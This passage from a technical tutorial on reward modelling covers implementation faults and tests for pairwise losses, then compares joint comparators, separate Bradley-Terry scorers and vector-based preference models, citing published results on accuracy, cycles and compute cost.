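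**Unequal truncation.** If the program cuts sequences at a maximum length, the longer response may lose its ending while the shorter one stays complete. Chosen responses tend to be longer, so they lose their endings more often. Cutting from the left is no better, because it removes part of the prompt from only one row, so the prompt offset no longer cancels. TRL drops a pair if either sequence exceeds the limit, 1,024 tokens by default. This keeps the comparison fair but removes long responses from the training data, and the model may later have to score many of them.

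**Low precision.** Bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 64 and 128 it can represent only multiples of 0.5. Scores of 100.2 and 100.0 both round to 100, and the margin of 0.2 becomes zero. Scores of 0.2 and 0.0 would have kept nearly the right margin. An offset that cancels in exact arithmetic can therefore still distort the margin, which is a practical reason to centre the scores. OpenRLHF has an option to compute the loss in 32 bits when the 16-bit loss is unstable. This makes the subtraction accurate but can't restore digits that the head has already rounded away, so the head's output should be in 32 bits too.

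The loss formula can also fail in 32-bit arithmetic. At a margin of −100, a simple implementation of the sigmoid returns zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Lambert's code and the early TRL trainer use a combined log-sigmoid function, which gives the correct loss of 100.

### Tests

Some of these faults are easy to find because the right answer is known in advance. If the same text is both the chosen and the rejected response, the margin must be zero, the loss 0.693 and the gradient zero for every weight. Checking only the loss would miss a coding error that stops the gradient from flowing through the rejected response. The loss would still be exactly 0.693, but the gradient would be half the chosen score's gradient with its sign reversed.

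Swapping two different responses must flip the sign of the margin. The loss then changes by exactly the size of the margin, since

$$\log(1 + e^{m}) - \log(1 + e^{-m}) = m$$

For a pair with a margin of 2, the loss should go from 0.127 to 2.127.

Another useful test is to score each response alone, without padding, and compare the result with the score that the training code assigns to it in a batch of mixed lengths. The three tests catch different faults:

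| Fault | Identical responses | Swapped responses | Alone and in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different dropout masks | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Rejected tokens attend to chosen ones in a shared sequence | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Alternating rows split into halves | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| No gradient from one response | Caught by the gradient | Missed | Missed |
| Score read at the wrong token because of padding | Missed | Missed | Caught |
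| Unequal truncation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Rounded scores | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A batch used to test the split between chosen and rejected scores should contain at least two pairs with different prompts. With only one pair, the chosen row comes first and the rejected row second whether the rows alternate or all the chosen rows are grouped first, so the test can't detect a wrong split. With two pairs in alternating rows, splitting the batch into halves would subtract the second prompt's scores from the first prompt's.

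After truncation, the code needs to check directly that both rows start with the same complete prompt and end with the closing token. Running the same pairs in 32-bit precision and comparing the margins can reveal rounding problems. The plain two-call version, run in 32-bit precision on a small model, also provides good reference gradients for checking versions that use a single pass, separate backpropagation or a shared prompt.

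The developer should turn off extra terms in the loss before running these tests. With a required gap of 3, two identical responses have a loss of 3.05. If two identical responses each score 2, the centring penalty at TRL's recommended weight of 0.01 adds 0.16 to the loss and produces a nonzero gradient.

Inspecting the gradient is also better than checking whether the weights have moved. Rounding can leave a gradient of, say, one millionth where the exact value is zero. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size, so even a gradient that small would change the weight by nearly the full learning rate on the first step.

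## Models that read both responses together

A joint comparator reads the prompt and both responses in one input and returns a preference between them. It deliberately lets tokens in one response attend to the other, which would be a bug in the training code for a shared scorer.

### What separate scores leave out

If two 60-line programs differ only in line 40, a joint comparator can match the two versions of that line and predict which one is right. A separate scorer has a harder task, though not an impossible one. It reads each program without the other, so it has to score both accurately enough for a single line to affect the margin between their scores.

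Circular preferences, however, are impossible for a separate scorer to represent. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whatever the three scores are, the margins add up to zero:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

If people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, a model that scores each response separately can get at most two of the three pairs right. The score differences (A minus B, B minus C, and C minus A) add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. If the three preferences are equally common in the data, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, and the model then gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

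### Are real preferences circular?

Reward models usually learn from the pooled labels of many people, and pooling can produce a cycle of preferences even if every judge is consistent. Suppose three judges rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers the same explanation for cycles in language models' choices, which may mix several coherent orderings. If so, finding out which ordering applies to a given user or prompt would be more useful than reproducing the cycle.

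Noise also creates cycles. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Someone who picks their real favourite 80% of the time would agree with themselves at this rate, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If that person had a perfectly consistent ranking and made errors equally often on every pair, the share of triples that looked circular would still be

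$$0.8^2 \times 0.2 + 0.2^2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$$

In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined a larger collection of about 94,000 human comparisons of answers about videos into a graph with 57,998 preferences. Their algorithm deleted 22% of these to remove every cycle, though it may have deleted more than necessary because it is greedy. They attribute the cycles to disagreement between annotators.

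Language models that act as judges produce cycles at very different rates. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that flipped coins would produce a cycle in 25% of all triples, or more if the count excludes triples that can't form one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cycles with a stronger judge. Written reasoning made pairwise judges more accurate but also made them produce cycles more often. Rewording the instructions helped only to a limited extent in an earlier trial of six prompt templates, according to *ELSPR* (2025).

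Counting cycles also treats near-ties the same as clear contradictions. In an example from *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge prefers A to B and B to C with certainty. The count is the same whether the judge gives A a 49% or a 0% chance of beating C, so the paper also measures how far the probabilities depart from transitivity.

Cycles are fairly common in preference data, but noise and disagreement between people could explain many of them. A model that fits every cycle would partly be fitting errors.

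### From two responses to one preference

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, turned Llama 3 8B into a joint comparator without adding a score head:

1. The program writes the prompt, a marker for response A, the text of A, a marker for response B and the text of B.
2. The language model predicts the next token, which should be the letter of the better response. Training on the correct letter is ordinary next-token training.
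3. The program reads the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the two letters and computes the preference for A as $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$.

The result can depend on which response comes first, because in a model like Llama the second response's tokens can attend to the first's but not the other way round. Dong and colleagues shuffled the order during training, which removes any systematic advantage to favouring one position. Shuffling doesn't force the model to give matching answers in the two orders, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the output of such models as still highly asymmetric after shuffling.

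Running the comparator in both orders and subtracting removes the effect, as in the two-player network from *Model inference for ranking from pairwise comparisons*. Let $s(a,b)$ be the log-odds that $a$ wins when it comes first, meaning the logarithm of its probability of winning divided by its probability of losing. The corrected preference is

$$\bar{s}(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(a,b) - s(b,a)\big]$$

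Suppose the comparator returns a logit of 1.2 when $a$ comes first and 0.4 when $b$ does. It favours the first response both times, with probabilities of 76.9% and 59.9%. The corrected logit for $a$ is $(1.2 - 0.4)/2 = 0.4$, which gives a 59.9% probability that $a$ is preferred. The other 0.8 of the original 1.2 is the bonus for coming first. The correction takes two passes and doesn't rule out cycles, in which $a$ is preferred to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$.

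*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) introduced PairRanker, also known as PairRM, an early model for comparing chatbot responses by reading them together. It is built from DeBERTa, an encoder with 400 million parameters. Unlike Llama, DeBERTa lets every token attend to both earlier and later tokens. PairRanker gives each response a score, but both scores depend on the whole input, so the same response can get different scores when paired with different responses. The training labels came from BARTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer.

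Jiang and colleagues used PairRanker to choose among 11 language models' answers to each of 5,000 test prompts, with ChatGPT as the judge. Its choices had an average rank of 3.20 out of 11, compared with 3.50 and 3.66 for two methods that score each answer separately and 3.90 for always using the best single model. The three ranking methods also differed in their losses and networks, so the gain may not come from reading the answers together. The printed loss mistakenly omits the loser's score, so a model could minimise it by scoring every answer highly. Anyone who reimplements it needs to add a term for the loser.

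### Judges that write out their reasoning

A generative judge writes an analysis before its verdict. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters to do this with reinforcement learning on 22,000 synthetic preference pairs. They gave the judge each pair in both orders. To discourage order effects, they gave one of the rewards only if the judge picked the right response both times.

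Position-consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders. By this measure, the 8-billion-parameter judge reached 42.0% on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and 48.3% on FollowBenchEval, which tests detailed instructions. The 70-billion-parameter judge reached 60.0% and 69.3%. A model that scored each response separately and at random would get about 50%, because the order can't affect its choice.

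Whitehouse and colleagues ran PPE, a larger benchmark, with each pair of responses in a single random order. The bigger judge scored 69.6%, compared with 67.5% for a 27-billion-parameter model that scores each response separately. The smaller judge scored lower than Armo, another separate scorer (59.8% against 60.9%). The models differed in training data as well as design, so these figures don't show which design is better.

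Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that reads one response, writes an analysis and gives a score from 0 to 10. In training, this judge scores each response in a pair separately and is rewarded if the chosen response gets the higher score. This is close to ordinary reward-model training. *PaTaRM* (2025) also uses pairs to train a generative judge of single responses. The order of the responses can't affect such a judge's scores, but the judge can't attend to one response while scoring the other.

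### Separate and joint scoring on the same backbone

Dong and colleagues trained a separate scorer and a joint comparator from the same Llama 3 8B model on the same collection of pairs. Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison with two vision-language models of 4 billion parameters. Their joint model puts all the candidate responses in one input and reads a score at the end of each. The figures are percentages correct, on RewardBench for Dong and colleagues and averaged over six image and video benchmarks for Yang and colleagues:

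| Comparison | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, chat | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Dong and colleagues, hard chat | 65.1 | 65.8 |
| Dong and colleagues, safety | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Dong and colleagues, reasoning | 86.4 | 94.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, Molmo2-4B | 54.0 | 64.8 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.0 | 65.1 |

The gain of 8.3 points on reasoning fits the example of the two programs, because RewardBench's reasoning pairs often differ by a small but decisive error. But separate scoring can do as well with other data. Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model from Llama 3.1 8B on the Skywork pairs, and it scored 96.5% on the same category. The joint comparator in Dong and colleagues' experiment also kept the language model's own output layer, while the separate scorer needed a newly trained head.

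Yang and colleagues' results vary with the backbone. With Qwen3-VL, separate scoring was better on three of the six benchmarks, by 2.3 to 4.1 points, and joint scoring was better on the other three, by 6.8 to 9.2. They trained the separate scorers with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs, but the joint models with a loss for picking the best of all the responses in a sample. The training data may also have differed between the separate and joint Qwen3-VL models, because the paper reports nearly the same figures for joint scoring in its main results, where training used up to six times as much data.

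*ReinDriveGen* (2026), a paper on generated driving scenes, compares a model that reads both images together with one that scores each image separately, on a frozen image backbone. The pairwise model was more accurate on the test set, at 95%. However, the separate scorer ended in a sigmoid, which kept its scores between 0 and 1. The margin between two scores could never exceed 1, so the scorer could never give the better image more than a 73.1% chance of being preferred, and its loss stayed large even on pairs it ordered correctly. An ordinary reward model doesn't have this disadvantage.

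### A vector for each response

Zhang and colleagues found a way to represent cycles while still reading each response separately. Their general preference model (GPM) gives each response a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version the vector has two numbers, and the log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are

$$s(i,j) = v_{i,1}\,v_{j,2} - v_{i,2}\,v_{j,1}$$

Swapping the responses flips the sign of the score, a property called skew symmetry, so the model needs no second pass to remove order effects. For vectors of length 1, the formula equals the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$, measured counterclockwise. If A is at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, each of the three comparisons in the cycle has an angle of 120 degrees and a score of 0.866. A therefore beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 70.4%.

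The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every vector has the form $(r, 1)$, and the formula reduces to $r_i - r_j$. Longer vectors add up several two-number comparisons. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough of these comparisons, the model can reproduce any table of preferences that reverses when the two responses are swapped. The trained model also multiplies each comparison by a weight that depends on the prompt.

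Researchers tested the GPM on cyclic preferences using responses rated for several qualities. They let a different quality decide each comparison so that the preferences formed cycles. The GPM predicted every preference correctly in all four datasets, while the Bradley-Terry models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%, consistent with their limit of two correct pairs out of three. The results show that the GPM can learn cyclic preferences, but they don't show that people have them, because the cycles were constructed for the test.

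Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 Skywork pairs. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone, the GPM averaged between 80.3 and 82.3 on RewardBench, depending on the number of dimensions in its vectors, compared with 74.9 for the Bradley-Terry model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the GPM averaged between 91.4 and 91.9, compared with 90.6. The ability to represent cycles can't directly explain these gains, because each test item is a single pair and a scorer can put any single pair in the right order. The GPM also rescales its vectors to length 1, which limits the size of the preferences and may have helped. The Gemma baseline looks weak too, since Xie and colleagues' ordinary Bradley-Terry model averaged 78.6 with the same backbone and essentially the same data.

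Training a language model requires one number per response, so Zhang and colleagues score each response by its average preference over a sample of rivals. In the perfect cycle above, with one copy of each response, all three averages are zero. Any such table of preferences can be split into differences between these averages and a circular remainder. If training uses the averages alone, the remainder influences the policy only when the mix of rivals changes. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on a split of this kind, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the GPM for reinforcement learning.

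In tests by the GPM's own developers, policies trained with the GPM had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than those trained with Bradley-Terry rewards, but they wrote longer responses. With 8-billion-parameter reward models and three rounds of the new training method, the raw win rate was 41.5% with the GPM and 38.6% with Bradley-Terry. Responses averaged 3,249 tokens with the GPM and 1,969 with Bradley-Terry. After a correction for length, the win rate was 39.0% with the GPM and 40.4% with Bradley-Terry.

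*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) raises the question of why not always use a model that allows cycles, since it assumes less. One reason is that scoring responses on a single scale lets the model learn from indirect evidence. If A beats B and B beats C, a model that scores each response separately can predict how A compares with C without a label for that pair, while a fully general comparator may need one.

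### The cost of comparing many responses

Sixteen responses need 16 scores. They form $16 \times 15 / 2 = 120$ pairs, so a joint comparator needs 120 passes, or 240 to run every pair in both orders. Each pass is also longer because it contains two responses. If the prompt and each response have 500 tokens, the totals are as follows:

| Method | Passes | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 16 | 16,000 |
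| Separate scores with a shared prompt | 1 | 8,500 |
| All pairs, one order | 120 | 180,000 |
| All pairs, both orders | 240 | 360,000 |
| Sequential scan, one order | 15 | 22,500 |
| Sequential scan, both orders | 30 | 45,000 |
| All responses in one joint input | 1 | 8,500 |

A sequential scan compares the winner of each comparison with the next response, so it picks one winner from 16 responses in 15 comparisons. Jiang and colleagues offer this as a way to reduce PairRanker's computation, running each comparison with the two responses in both orders. The scan works well if the preferences are consistent. But if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the response compared last always wins.

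A generative judge needs even more compute because it produces its analysis one token at a time. At 500 tokens per verdict, 240 verdicts require generating 120,000 tokens. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes some of these methods as infeasible for reinforcement learning because they also sample several analyses for each comparison.

Yang and colleagues avoid the growth in the number of pairs by scoring all the responses in one pass. This was up to 3.9 times as fast as separate passes with four responses about a video, and about twice as fast with images. Most of the saving comes from processing the video or image only once, which a model that scores each response separately could also do through prompt sharing. The order of the responses can also affect the joint model's scores, because the first response can't attend to the others while the last can attend to all of them. Yang and colleagues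 shuffle the responses during training to reduce this effect.

### Interaction distillation

In *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, Zang (2025) tries to give a model that scores each response separately some of the behaviour of a joint model. Zang argues that attention in ordinary reward models is too concentrated on the end of the text because tokens can attend only to earlier tokens in the same response and because "Siamese encoding" prevents attention between the chosen and rejected responses.

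His method uses a teacher, a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The teacher reads both responses together, each with its prompt, and produces an attention map, a table of how strongly each token attends to every other token. The reward model, built from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, processes the responses separately. During training, the program uses the attention vectors from the reward model's last layer to calculate the attention map it would have produced if every token could attend to every other, within and between the responses.

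The loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty for the distance between the two models' attention maps. The penalty has four parts: the chosen response's attention to itself, the rejected response's attention to itself, and the attention in each direction between them. Zang reports that this adds 5% to the average time per batch and 3% to GPU memory use. The score doesn't use the calculated maps, so the finished model reads one response per call with no extra computation. But it still can't compare two responses token by token or represent a cycle of preferences.

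Zang trained policies on the new reward model's scores and on those of an ordinary one, and had GPT-4o compare their responses. The figures are averages over five rounds of 100 samples each, and the win rate leaves out ties:

| Task | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 37 | 39 | 24 | 60.66% |
| Harmless dialogue | 42 | 36 | 22 | 65.63% |
| Summaries | 49 | 21 | 30 | 62.03% |

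If a tie counts as half a win, the rates are 56.5%, 60.0% and 59.5%. If each task used 500 different prompts, each win rate in the table would have a standard error of nearly three points, so the advantage is probably real, at least as judged by GPT-4o. It would be less certain if the rounds reused prompts.

The experiments partly separate the effect of attention between responses from that of two-way attention within a response. When Zang removed each half of the penalty in turn, the average win rate on the two dialogue tasks fell by 8.30 points without the within-response half and by only 2.44 points without the between-response half. At this sample size, chance could easily produce a difference of 2.44 points. Without the between-response half, the reward model learned nothing from the teacher about attention between responses, but the policy still won about 61% of the decided comparisons.

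Zang reports the same pattern on a separate benchmark, RMB, where accuracy drops by 1.48 and 0.55 points. The printed scores give smaller drops, 0.98 and 0.05, but one score is probably a misprint, because the average in his text also matches the larger drops. Whichever figures are correct, his results support the complaint about one-way attention better than the one about Siamese encoding. A more direct test would train a joint comparator and a separate scorer with two-way attention on the same backbone and pairs.

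### Which design suits which use

In reinforcement learning, a model that scores each response separately is usually the practical choice. Training may need scores for many responses to each of thousands of prompts, and PPO can work with a single response per prompt, in which case a comparator has no second response to read. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, adds that a judge whose verdict changes with the order of the responses would give the policy contradictory rewards, and that if each response is compared with only a few others, its reward depends on which ones. The paper therefore uses pairs to train the reward model but single-response scores to train the policy.

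The strongest evidence for joint scoring comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained Molmo2-4B with GRPO on groups of four responses, using either joint or separate scoring. Joint scoring raised the win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended questions about images, from 54.6% to 60.2%, while separate scoring raised it to 55.8%. They attribute the larger gain to the direct comparison between responses. However, separate scoring was much less accurate with this backbone in their earlier comparison, so a better separate scorer might have closed some of the gap. GRPO already compares the responses to a prompt with one another, so it is a natural setting for joint scoring.

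Joint comparison is practical when there are only a few candidates. Four responses form six pairs, which take 12 passes if the model reads each pair in both orders. With 16 candidates, a developer can score each one separately and then compare only the top four in pairs, which takes 28 passes instead of the 240 needed to compare every pair in both orders. This works as long as the separate scorer ranks the best response in its top four.

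Joint comparators are best suited to judging a single pair with a small but important difference, such as two proofs that differ at one step. The reasoning results from Dong and colleagues support this, although a separate scorer reached the same accuracy with better data. The comparator should be given the pair in both orders. If its verdicts conflict, recording a tie or asking a person to decide is safer than accepting either one.
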